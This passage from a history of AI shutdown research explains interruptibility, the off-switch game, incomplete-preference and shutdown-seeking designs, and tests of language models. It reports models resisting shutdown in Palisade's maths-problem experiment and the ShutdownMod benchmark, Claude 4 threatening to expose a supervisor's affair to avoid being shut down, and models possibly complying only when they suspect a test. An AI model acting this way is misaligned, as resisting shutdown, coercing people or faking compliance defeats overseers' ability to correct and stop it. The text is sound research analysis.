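The paper leaves two practical questions open. The first is how to handle scheduled interruptions. If people stop a robot every night at two o'clock, they want it to finish its work safely beforehand, but an agent that acts as if nobody will stop it has no reason to do so. The second is whether every learning algorithm can easily be made safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong gave policy search, which adjusts an agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action, as an uncertain case. Developers now commonly train language models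 with methods from this family.

### The big red button

On 1 June 2016, MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* announced the work as research on "error-tolerant agent designs". Oxford's announcement was similarly restrained. Pickles, in *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer*, wrote that the method keeps agents from learning about interruptions or trying to avoid them. But the paper's abstract mentioned an operator pressing "the big red button", and journalists liked the phrase. Newsweek reported that DeepMind researchers had proposed an off switch to prevent advanced machines from ignoring commands and going rogue.

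In *Interruptibility*, a wiki page last edited in February 2017, Yudkowsky called the paper "groundbreaking" but complained about "uninformed media coverage". He pointed out that the method changes only what happens after an actual interruption, so it does nothing about an AI that foresees one. He also argued that a sufficiently advanced AI that knew about the interruptibility code would have no reason to keep it. These objections are right, and they apply to the paper's own remark about superintelligence as well as to the media coverage.

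Miles, who had suggested the word "corrigible", brought the older problem to a wider audience on the YouTube channel Computerphile. In March 2017, *AI "stop button" problem* (Miles, 2017) explained the two failures that Soares and colleagues had proved, in which a robot either resists its button or tries to get it pressed. A sequel that August, *Stop Button Solution?* (Computerphile, 2017), presented a promising answer from Berkeley called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot and a person both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The off-switch game applies this framework to a single decision.

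### The off-switch game

The robot is considering an action that would give the person utility *U*. The person knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot moves first and has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the person, perhaps by disabling its off switch. It can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch. Or it can switch itself off. The robot aims to maximise the person's utility, so both receive the same payoff.

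| Robot's choice | Payoff if the person presses the switch | Payoff if the person allows the action |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Propose and wait | 0 | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the robot's incentive to leave the decision to the person by

Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max{E[*U*], 0},

where π(*U*) is now the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*. The first term is what the robot expects if it waits, and the second is the better of acting at once and switching itself off.

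For example, suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. A rational person will allow the action if it's worth +10 and press the switch if it's worth −20, so waiting has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Δ is 8 − 4 = 4, so the robot leaves its switch alone.

If the person is rational, Δ is never negative, and it is positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad (Theorem 1). With a rational person in charge, the robot gets *U* whenever *U* is positive and 0 whenever it's negative. If the robot decides for itself, it has to make the same choice in every case. Choosing the better option in each case can't be worse on average than choosing one option for all of them.

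This is an application of the value of information. The theorem applies even when the robot has little doubt. If it is 99% sure that the action is worth +10 and sees a 1% chance that it is worth −20, the expected value is 9.7 for acting at once and 9.9 for waiting, because the human would switch it off in the bad case. The robot therefore still waits.

Unlike the coffee robot, which treated a press as bad luck, this robot learns from a press that the action would have scored −20, so it is better off stopped. If it expected the person to press the switch at random, allowing the action with probability *p* whatever the value of *U*, it would learn nothing from a press. Waiting would then score 4*p*, which is never more than the 4 it gets by acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared being switched off in this way to being struck by lightning.

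"The Off-Switch Game" contrasts its model with the indifferent agents of 2015, which at best don't care what happens to the switch. The robot in the game has a reason to preserve the switch and no reason to turn itself off.

### Correction as information in 2001 and 2016

The central idea had appeared fifteen years earlier in *Creating Friendly AI*, where a programmer's objection counted as evidence about the AI's own goal.

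The off-switch game supplies the mathematics that Yudkowsky's 2001 design lacked, but it is less ambitious. He wanted an AI that could treat its whole design as a possible mistake, whereas the robot in the game always treats its starting probabilities and its model of the person as correct.

The documented link between the forums and the off-switch game is in the problem it addresses, not in its solution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cited *Corrigibility*, which Yudkowsky and Armstrong co-wrote, and called their model "similar in spirit" to its shutdown problem. They didn't cite the 2001 book. *Corrigibility* expressed doubt that uncertainty about utility would help much, so they could hardly have taken the idea from it as a recommendation.

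Independent discovery is quite plausible, because the value of information was already a standard concept in decision theory. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, traces the relevant theorem to a 1967 paper by the statistician Good, who warned three years later that a machine might choose its own operators.

### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the person in the example makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting then scores

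8 × (1 − *e*) − 4 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*.

This equals 4 when *e* is 1/3. If the person errs more often than that, the robot does better by disabling the switch.

The limit falls as the robot becomes more confident. Let *G* be the expected gain from the cases where the action is good and *L* the expected loss from the cases where it's bad. Acting at once scores *G* − *L*, and waiting scores (1 − *e*) × *G* − *e* × *L*. As long as acting at once beats doing nothing, waiting is better only if

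*e* < *L* / (*G* + *L*).

In the original example, *G* is 8 and *L* is 4, so the robot stops deferring if the person makes mistakes more than 1/3 of the time. For the robot that is 99% sure, *G* is 9.9 and *L* is 0.2, which lowers that threshold to about 2%.

Sometimes people would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagined a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge whether it's driving badly, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. But an overconfident robot could regard an adult the way this car regards the toddler.

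They didn't assume that people make every kind of mistake equally often. Their model has a person who errs mostly when little is at stake, and who allows an action with probability

π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β)),

where a larger β means a less reliable person. If β is 10, the person allows the +10 action about 73% of the time and the −20 action about 12% of the time. Waiting then scores about 5.4, so the robot still defers. As β grows without limit, both probabilities approach 50% and waiting scores only 2.

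When the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Theorem 2 gives

Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × P(correction).

Here, π′ is how quickly the chance of approval rises with *U*, and a correction is any decision that overrides the robot's best guess. In the first term, both the robot's uncertainty and the person's good judgement strengthen the incentive to defer. The second term is what the robot would lose if corrections were random.

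Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumptions of a bell curve and a particular formula for human error. They found that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value if it's good and if it's bad, and the chance that the person decides correctly in each case. Their work grew out of a MIRIx workshop, one of a series of local meetings that MIRI supported.

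If the two kinds of error have separate probabilities, *e*₁ for wrongly stopping a good action and *e*₂ for wrongly allowing a bad one, waiting scores 8 − 8*e*₁ − 4*e*₂. (This follows the proof in the paper, because the theorem as printed uses the wrong probability in the last term.) A nervous person who stops half of the good actions and all of the bad ones reduces the score to 4, and so does a careless person who allows everything. In both cases the robot no longer gains by waiting. A robot may therefore have no reason to bypass a supervisor who never uses the switch, but may bypass one who uses it slightly too often.

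Neth shows that errors can matter even when the person makes none, because the robot may mishear them. The example adapts one of Russell's, in which an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob first thinks her utility is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking at once has an expected utility of 10. Asking first has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18, because Alice has a 60% chance of saying yes and the hotel is worth 30 on average if she does. If the range is instead −10 to 90, the expected utility is 40 for booking and 40.5 for asking.

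If the line is noisy, Rob will sometimes hear "yes" as "no" or the reverse. With the first range, *G* is 18 and *L* is 8, so asking is worthwhile as long as Rob mishears less than about 31% of answers. With the second, *G* is 40.5 and *L* is 0.5, so the limit is only about 1.2%. This is a serious practical objection because few channels between people and machines are that reliable, and people may misstate what they want even when the machine hears them perfectly.

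### The wrong amount of doubt, and the wrong kind

Designers might try to keep the robot deferential by making it less sure of itself than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where a designer sells robots to many customers. The robot knows how customers' preferences vary and gets a noisy hint about what its own customer wants, which the designer can make it trust less than it should. Distrusting the hint strengthens the robot's incentive to wait, but beyond a certain point it makes the robot less useful to the customer. The loss is greater if the robot has to choose among several actions, because a robot that ignores what it has learned may propose the wrong one.

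"The Off-Switch Game" concludes that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective, so designers should represent the robot's uncertainty accurately. This advice is sensible but assumes that someone knows the accurate level of uncertainty.

The robot's uncertainty can also rest on a faulty model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left faulty models for later work, and in 2018 Ryan Carey relaxed the assumption that the robot and the person have exactly the same payoffs. Suppose, in the same example, that the bad outcome harms the neighbours, but the designers forgot to include neighbours in the robot's model. The robot therefore values that outcome at +1 instead of −20. It expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 from acting at once, but only 8 from waiting, because the person will stop the action in the bad case. The robot therefore acts without waiting,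 even though the person is perfectly rational and would have prevented the harm.

### A robot that has learned enough

Yudkowsky's main objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference, is that uncertainty about utility gives a robot a reason to learn from people but only a temporary reason to obey them. Pressing the off switch is useful to the robot only if it gives the robot new information. Once the robot has learned everything it can about what people want, it can predict their objections and has already taken them into account. The robot may still have some doubt, but a press no longer reduces that doubt, so the robot does whatever scores best on average given what it still doesn't know.

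Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a version of this in their conclusion. In their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about *U*. If it had other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide. If the person errs 10% of the time and the robot can learn *U* exactly by reading old emails, deferring scores 8 − 12 × 0.1 = 6.8, while disabling the switch and reading the emails scores 8.

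The Berkeley group largely accepts this but denies that it is a fault. In the paper on the game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that a robot that knows *U* precisely should act to prevent a person's mistakes. Such a robot does what the person really wants, as the car does for the toddler. They added that even a robot that knows someone's utility function may need an off switch, because the person may know something about the world that the robot doesn't.

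This answer works if the robot has learned the person's actual values. If its model can't represent those values, further evidence will make it confident in the least bad of its wrong hypotheses. It will then stop deferring to the person, as the paperclip AI would once it knew humanity's favourite colour. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strongest when combined with Carey's. An off switch is most valuable when the designers have made a mistake they don't know about, and the game doesn't guarantee that the robot will defer in that case.

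### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows and more. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-authored, removed this assumption. In its main example, an assistant has some code that is supposed to delete a person's files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

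| Operating system | Payoff from running old code | Payoff from running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, a person with version 1.0 refuses, because running unknown code is worth −1 on average. A person with version 2.0 agrees, because running it is worth 2 on average. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Although both parties are rational and want the same thing, the best plan has the assistant bypass the off switch half the time.

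Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant can always defer to a person who knows everything it knows, and need never defer if it knows everything the person knows. The second result makes precise an idea close to Yudkowsky's objection. They also found, counterintuitively, that giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less, even though more information never lowers the best possible payoff.

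Complete communication solves the problem. If the assistant could tell the person which kind of code it had, the person would run it only on the right system, for an average payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. But messages too short to convey everything can also reduce deference, which is a concern for systems that handle far more data than they can explain.

The assistant in this example bypasses the switch for the person's benefit, so nobody in the game has reason to object. Outside the game, people would have to distinguish it from an assistant that bypasses the switch because its goals are wrong, and they might not be able to do so from its behaviour alone.

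### Does asking always pay?

Neth also questions whether the robot will want to learn. Good's theorem requires an agent that maximises expected utility, can get evidence for free, and is certain it will update its probabilities correctly. Some theories of rational choice give extra weight to the worst outcomes. An agent that follows one of them may refuse free evidence because the evidence might mislead it. Designers might want to build such agents, since many people share this attitude to risk.

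Correct updating is also hard to compute. No fast general method is known, so real machines can only approximate it. An advanced AI may realise that its updating could go wrong, and Neth argues that any such doubt can make it rational to refuse information in some situations. This objection seems weaker than the one about noisy answers. It removes the guarantee, but a tiny doubt matters only when the benefit of asking is also tiny.

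Asking the person may also lower the payoff. Garber and colleagues note that Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the game's main results hold only if asking has no such effect. In the example where the robot is 99% sure, waiting is worth only 0.2 more than acting, so the robot will not ask if bothering the person lowers the payoff by 0.3.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) included both the learning and its costs. They objected that Wängberg and colleagues represent an irrational person as someone who deliberately picks the worse option, and that the robot in that model never learns what the person prefers. In their version, the person first sends the robot a message listing choices between pairs of options. In one example, the options are risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates the person's taste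 from the list, then decides whether to make a new recipe at once, do nothing, or ask.

If asking carries no penalty, a robot that is uncertain about a rational person's preferences always does best by asking. If the person sometimes confuses similar options, the robot still needs to be uncertain to ask, but uncertainty alone may not be enough. If asking carries a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never asks, even when the person is perfectly rational. Benavoli and colleagues also considered people who can't rank two options, either because they can't tell them apart or have conflicting aims. They expect such people's preferences to be harder to learn, which should make the robot ask more often.

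Benavoli and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned a person's taste from 30 noisy choices. Robots that kept track of their uncertainty, even roughly, sometimes deferred to the person, while a robot that kept only its single best estimate never did. This follows almost directly from the model, because a robot with one estimate treats that estimate as certain, and it then calculates that deferring to a fallible person can only make the outcome worse. They concluded that developers should not build such systems from neural networks that give no measure of uncertainty.

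## 2018–2026: shutdown proposals that change the assumptions, and tests on language models

By 2018 researchers knew of faults in both utility indifference and the off-switch game. Koen Holtman kept repairing the correction term and published a construction in 2019, but most later proposals drop an assumption the earlier arguments made about agents, such as that an agent can rank any two outcomes or that it would rather stay on.

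### What follows from ordinary preferences

The coffee robot and the agents in *Corrigibility* all maximise expected utility. Thornley proved three theorems showing that much weaker assumptions lead to the same shutdown problem.

The First Theorem is about an agent that can leave its button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and whose choice affects only the chance of a press. The agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome in which it stays on, and to cause one if it prefers shutdown. Most of the theorem's six conditions are mild. For example, the agent must think at least one step ahead and prefer a higher chance of the better outcome to a lower one. The most doubtful condition is that the agent doesn't mind tampering with the button in itself.

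This theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference either way, but the Second Theorem shows how rarely an agent can lack one. Suppose an agent can find from zero to five facts in either a short life (ending in early shutdown) or a long one. To be useful, it has to prefer more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. Suppose also that its preferences are complete, meaning that whenever it prefers neither of two outcomes, it values them exactly equally. If it values three facts in a short life and two in a long one equally, it must prefer four facts in a short life to two in a long one. Each long life can therefore tie with at most one short life. Of the 36 pairs of a short life and a long one, the agent can be neutral about at most six, and in the remaining pairs, at least 30, it has a reason to influence the button.

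The Third Theorem concerns what an agent will give up to prevent shutdown. An agent that would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today will also give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up, but an impatient agent is little use for long projects.

Designers could try to break the doubtful condition by training the agent to dislike tampering. Thornley thinks this can be at most part of a solution. An agent penalised for blocking its button may learn to avoid only that method, and not others such as misleading its operators, and nobody can yet look inside the agent to find out which lesson it learned. The dislike may also be too weak when the agent has unusually much to gain.

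Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that Thornley's theorems describe what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A request to stop is evidence that something has gone wrong, and an agent that respects people will also care whether it is disobeying them. Thorstad's example is a dog that would rather eat something it picked up on a walk but drops it when asked. Thorstad grants that the dog isn't always obedient but adds that "he will not eat me". This fits an agent whose training has mostly worked. Thornley is looking for a safeguard that holds when training hasn't worked, so the two disagree mainly about how badly training is likely to fail.

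### An agent that won't compare short lives with long ones

Thornley's own proposal drops the assumption of completeness. People's preferences are often incomplete. Someone may prefer mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, yet have no preference between pistachio and either one. If they considered pistachio exactly as good as plain mint, they would also prefer mint with chips to pistachio.

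Thornley wants an agent that has preferences between lives of the same length but not between lives of different lengths. When it has no preference, it chooses at random. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will press the fact-finder's button early, and the agent can lower this to 10% by giving up one fact.

| Action | Facts found if the press comes early | Facts found otherwise | Chance of an early press | Average number of facts |
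|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 4 | 10 | 50% | 7 |
| Try to prevent a press | 3 | 9 | 10% | 8.4 |

An ordinary agent interferes with the button, because 8.4 is more than 7. Thornley's agent compares short lives only with short lives and long ones only with long ones. Both actions leave some chance of each length, and interfering makes both lengths worse, so the agent leaves the button alone rather than choosing at random.

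The agent behaves as if it couldn't change its chance of being shut down. Unlike Armstrong's AI of 2010, it still considers the possibility of being shut down early, which gives it some reason to leave its work in good order. But neither agent has a reason not to interfere with its shutdown if it would lose nothing by doing so.

The proposal rejects Omohundro's claim that advanced systems will come to behave like expected-utility maximisers, which he based on the view that other systems waste resources. Incomplete preferences do create a risk of such waste. The ice-cream eater could swap mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up worse off. Thornley answers that an agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it, for instance by refusing plain mint after giving up mint with chips. Philosophers dispute whether that is rational, but engineers only need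 to be able to build an agent that does it.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) trained such agents with a reward that shrinks each time the agent chooses a lifespan it has chosen before. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to pick a lifespan at random and do its job well in the time it gets. Simple agents moving around a grid learned to do both.

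They score neutrality by how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the available lengths:

−Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length).

With two lengths, an even split scores 1, and a 90%–10% split scores about 0.47. The usefulness measure is the reward the agent collects divided by the most it could have collected in a life of that length.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the training to neural-network agents and to two small language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. The neural-network agents scored higher on usefulness than agents trained with a more conventional reward, by 11% or 18% depending on the learning algorithm. The language models then faced a new kind of situation, in which they could pay to influence when shutdown occurred.

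| Measure | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | from 0.62 to 0.30 | from 0.42 to 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | from 0.59 to 0.01 | from 0.53 to 0.00 |

The first row matters more for an agent that acts many times, although the second looks much better. If such an agent interferes with probability 0.3 on each of ten independent occasions, it has about a 97% chance of interfering at least once.

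Thorstad thinks the method makes an agent give up too much. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game two. A neutral agent plays the short game half the time, and it would still do so if the long game offered a hundred coins. As Cullen and colleagues recognise, the usefulness score leaves out this loss because it compares the agent only with others that had the same amount of time. The design is meant to make the agent ignore the benefits of running longer when it would have to interfere with its button to get them. Ignoring those benefits is a drawback, though, when people would be happy for the agent to keep itself running, for example by paying for repairs.

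### An AI that wants to be switched off

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes deliberately building an agent that seeks shutdown, which Soares and colleagues had treated as a failure. The AI's only final goal is to be shut down. People put obstacles in its way and offer to remove them in return for work.

Suppose the designers fear that the AI will learn to hack. They put its shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock. The AI has to do what people ask in order to be shut down, unless it can break the lock. If it can, it will open the safe and switch itself off instead of using its new skill on anything else. The safe works as a tripwire, like the hidden ones that Tallinn suggested in 2011, but it doesn't have to be secret because this AI is trying to set it off.

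The design drops the assumption, found in both the Vinge's prisoner and coffee robot examples, that the machine would prefer to keep running. It also reverses the purpose of the AI box, because the AI is meant to get through the wall as soon as it becomes dangerous. Finally, it avoids a problem Bostrom described, in which an agent that has made its 32 paperclips can keep checking the count forever, because an agent that has shut down can't check anything.

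*Corrigibility* raises the obvious objection that an AI that wants to be shut down may misbehave so that people will switch it off. This reverses the AI-box scenario, because the keeper has to resist an AI begging to be switched off. Goldstein and Robinson reply that such behaviour would show a fault in the obstacles between the AI and shutdown, but a safe one, because the AI ends up off. If they asked for cute pictures of animals and got disturbing ones, they would redesign the system and try again. For instance, they might answer misbehaviour with a slow shutdown that leaves the AI with too little computing power to do anything more about it, which would make misbehaving a worse route to shutdown than doing the task.

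Goldstein and Robinson add that a decisive objection would have to show that no set of obstacles could work, which conveniently puts the burden of proof on their critics. Disturbing pictures can teach a lesson without doing much harm, but a capable AI's quickest way to get switched off may be to do serious harm. Their reply therefore depends on the AI being able to reach its button before it can do much damage. They also note that an AI with access to a bomb might kill many people while destroying itself, a danger Tyler had also seen.

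*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Vincent Conitzer's paper for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, discusses when such a goal would be wise. Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, describes an AI inside two sandboxes. The outer one is as strong as people can make it. The inner one is deliberately weak, and the shutdown button lies just outside it. Any ability that would worry people should also let the AI out of the inner sandbox. For example, if people worry about unrestricted web access, visiting one particular website could shut the AI down. The AI also has a second goal, to be helpful, which it pursues when it can't reach the button.

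Conitzer sketches a proof that people using this method will never create a dangerous AI, if four things hold:

- Below every dangerous level of ability there is a lower level that already lets the AI out of the inner sandbox.
- People test an AI somewhere between those two levels before they try anything stronger.
- That AI presses the button immediately.
- People then stop building stronger AIs.

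Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and offers the proof mainly to show what could go wrong. The last assumption conflicts with the competitive pressure that Vinge described in 1993, since a developer whose AI keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox. Conitzer also worries that people might come to depend on an AI that later finds its button and switches itself off, and recommends the goal only as a failsafe on top of other methods. Even then, an AI that has learned to complete every task may finish its second goal before its first.

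### Obedience alone, or obedience first

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed in a 2024 series of forum posts, *CAST: Corrigibility as Singular Target*, that an AI should have no goal except being corrigible. It would fetch coffee because the people in charge had asked for it, and stop when they asked it to. The proposal drops the last of the five requirements in *Corrigibility*, that the agent otherwise pursues its normal goals. Harms's AI therefore never has to weigh normal work against keeping its off switch working.

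Harms also hoped that a nearly corrigible AI would help people find and repair its remaining faults. Yudkowsky had wanted the same from an AI that treats its own design as a possible mistake. But training would have to produce this one goal accurately enough for the repairs to go in the right direction, and an AI with no other values offers no protection against bad instructions.

The computer scientist Aran Nayebi keeps the ordinary task but puts it last. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, first posted in 2025, gives the agent five objectives in strict order:

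1. Wait for a person's decision.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid changes that close off future options.
5. Do the task.

The ranking resembles Asimov's laws, which someone on the Extropians list had wanted to hard-wire in 1999, though Nayebi doesn't cite them. Nayebi first argues that one ordinary reward isn't enough. If an agent gets nothing after shutting down, can tamper with its reward to get a very large one, and scores some disasters as slightly good, then maximising that reward can lead it to tamper instead of shutting down.

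Nayebi's remedy still adds the five objectives into one number, but weights the higher ones so heavily that the lower ones can't override them. Suppose waiting scores 1 and acting without permission scores −1, both multiplied by 100, and the task is worth between −10 and 10. If we ignore the middle three objectives, acting without permission loses 200 points compared with waiting and can gain at most 20. The agent therefore waits, because waiting earns points whatever it leads to.

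Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, Nayebi's agent waits even for someone who makes constant mistakes, such as the toddler on the way to preschool, so that game's error limits no longer apply. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can still do more harm than good. Showing that the design benefits anyone requires an extra assumption that people switch the agent off whenever they should expect it to do harm.

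The second objective also keeps the agent from wasting effort on guarding its off switch, a problem that worried Soares and colleagues. Nayebi's agent loses points if it changes the chance that the switch works from what it would be if the agent did nothing, and it gains none for extra protection.

The guarantee is much weaker over many rounds. Nayebi's theorem for that case requires every safety margin to be larger than

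2 × *M* × γ / (1 − γ),

where *M* is the sum of the first four weights plus the largest possible contribution from the task, and γ is how much a reward in the next round counts relative to one now. One of the margins can't exceed the fourth weight. *M* is more than four times that weight, because the first three weights are all larger. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ / (1 − γ) is below 1, which means that γ must be below 1/9. An agent this impatient would hardly plan at all, and by Thornley's Third Theorem impatient agents were never the difficult case.

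Nayebi says the framework isn't ready to use on current language models. It also can't guarantee how an agent will behave after someone has tampered with it. No procedure can determine, for every altered agent, whether it will ever misbehave, but people can check an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps.

### What language models do when someone tells them to stop

While theorists were changing the assumptions, other researchers began to test existing systems. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave thirteen language models maths problems to solve. Partway through, a message told the model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted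 between 88% and 95% of the time.

An instruction to allow the shutdown lowered the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted 67% of the time when told that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and 2% of the time when told that the instruction took priority over everything else.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about what people wanted. The original instructions contained two incompatible requests, to finish the problems and to shut down. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda strengthened the shutdown request and told three leading models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the models would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

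That last result is hard to reconcile with the view that the models were trying to survive, since the explanation described a greater threat to their survival. It is easier to reconcile with the coffee argument, because a robot that cares only about coffee has little reason to object if a better robot takes over the errand.

Thorstad adds that the experiment involved one harmless task and that most of the persistent resistance came from a single model. Both points are fair, but it still matters that some models continued the task when the shutdown request was poorly worded, because people won't always word such requests perfectly, especially in an emergency.

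A separate experiment by Anthropic in 2025 involved the person who controlled the shutdown, a role like that of the gatekeeper in the old debates. Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

In October 2026 Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, published a much broader test, *ShutdownMod*. They took records of AI agents at work on programming tasks, cut each record off at some point, inserted a request to stop and asked a model to continue. Seven models, 150 tasks, six kinds of request and ten cut-off points made 63,000 trials. The model could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its operator.

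Across all models, 0.8% of responses failed to comply on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark and 3.6% on the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark. The rate was 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. Biyani and colleagues also ran the benchmark tests without the signature check and planted fake shutdown requests in files the agents had to read. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Didn't comply, signature check available | Didn't comply, no signature check | Stopped for a fake request |
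|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Some apparent resistance is therefore sensible caution. Gemini almost always stopped for its operator, but also for most of the fakes. These figures show the importance of Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 assumption that only authorised signals could interrupt their agent.

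Caution can't explain every case. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. Some models said the task came first or was nearly finished. Kimi verified one request and then asked for a delay because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". Other failures look more like confusion. In nearly a fifth of the failures in the developers' sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. On SWE-bench, the model gave no reason in about half of the failures.

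### Goals, instructions and habits

Kimi's excuse fits the pre-2014 forum argument about machines with a fixed goal, as does the finding that models were most willing to stop when told that the task had been cancelled and nobody would use the work. For an agent that cares only about its task, *u* has then fallen to about the level of *s*, so the agent no longer has a reason to resist stopping.

Most of the other results fit the First Theorem less well. It predicts that an agent which prefers to stay on will act on that preference whenever it can do so without giving anything up. In Palisade's experiment, one added sentence took GPT-5 from frequent resistance to none. Qwen failed to comply in 0.9% of trials on one benchmark and 11.7% on the other. A warning that the model had nearly used up its budget, followed by an order to stop, sometimes made it hurry to finish. These results look like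 the behaviour of a system that has learned both to complete tasks and to follow instructions, but not which takes priority when they conflict.

Training could produce such a habit without any reasoning about survival. If developers reward a model for finished work and seldom interrupt it, the model gets far more practice at finishing than at stopping. The warehouse robot of 2016 had the opposite problem, too many interruptions, but in both cases the behaviour comes from what happened in training. The models' training data also includes many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, and none of these tests separates the influence of those stories from other influences.

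In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to connect training with the older argument. They assumed that training settles how an agent behaves in familiar situations and leaves every reward function that fits the training equally likely. Some of these functions favour shutdown in a new situation. Swapping the value such a function gives to being shut down with the value it gives to a state the agent can keep returning to produces another function that fits the training just as well, but makes a patient enough agent prefer to stay on. When there are many such states, only a small share of the possible reward functions favours shutdown.

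Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. An agent that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one, even if it has never seen one. Thorstad makes a related objection to earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that counting the goals that favour an action is a poor guide to what a particular agent will do. The 2026 results mostly support Thorstad, since every model usually stopped in situations it had probably never met in exactly that form. Qwen's uneven results show that what a model has learned doesn't carry over equally well to every setting.

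The low rates are weaker evidence against the older argument. Biyani and colleagues point out that they tested only goals stated in the prompt, and that a model might resist more to protect a goal it had acquired in training. Such a model might also behave well whenever it suspected a test. Two other language models, acting as judges, put the average probability that the benchmark transcripts were tests at about 95% or more. They gave the developers' sessions 79%, close to the 81% they gave real use. Four of the seven models complied every time in the developers' sessions.

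The experiment also begins only when the request arrives, so an AI that had already talked its operator out of sending one, as Yudkowsky imagined in 1999, would count as fully compliant.

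## 2012–2026: how the field has explained its own origins

People were writing histories of the argument about AI risk well before anyone tested language models for resistance to shutdown. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, wrote a timeline that starts with an 1863 essay by the novelist Samuel Butler and ends with Vinge's 1993 talk. It reprints Good's warning about a machine that picks its own operators. Muehlhauser concluded that the ideas had changed gradually as they passed from person to person, rather than appearing all at once in the minds of "a Few Great Men".

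One commenter doubted that the post had been worth Muehlhauser's time. The commenter wrote that few readers cared about history for its own sake, and that knowing who first made an argument doesn't help anyone decide what to do about AI. Muehlhauser replied that an accurate history discourages hero worship and shows how often people reach the same conclusion independently. He had also thought there was a remote chance of finding a good idea he hadn't seen elsewhere, but he found none.

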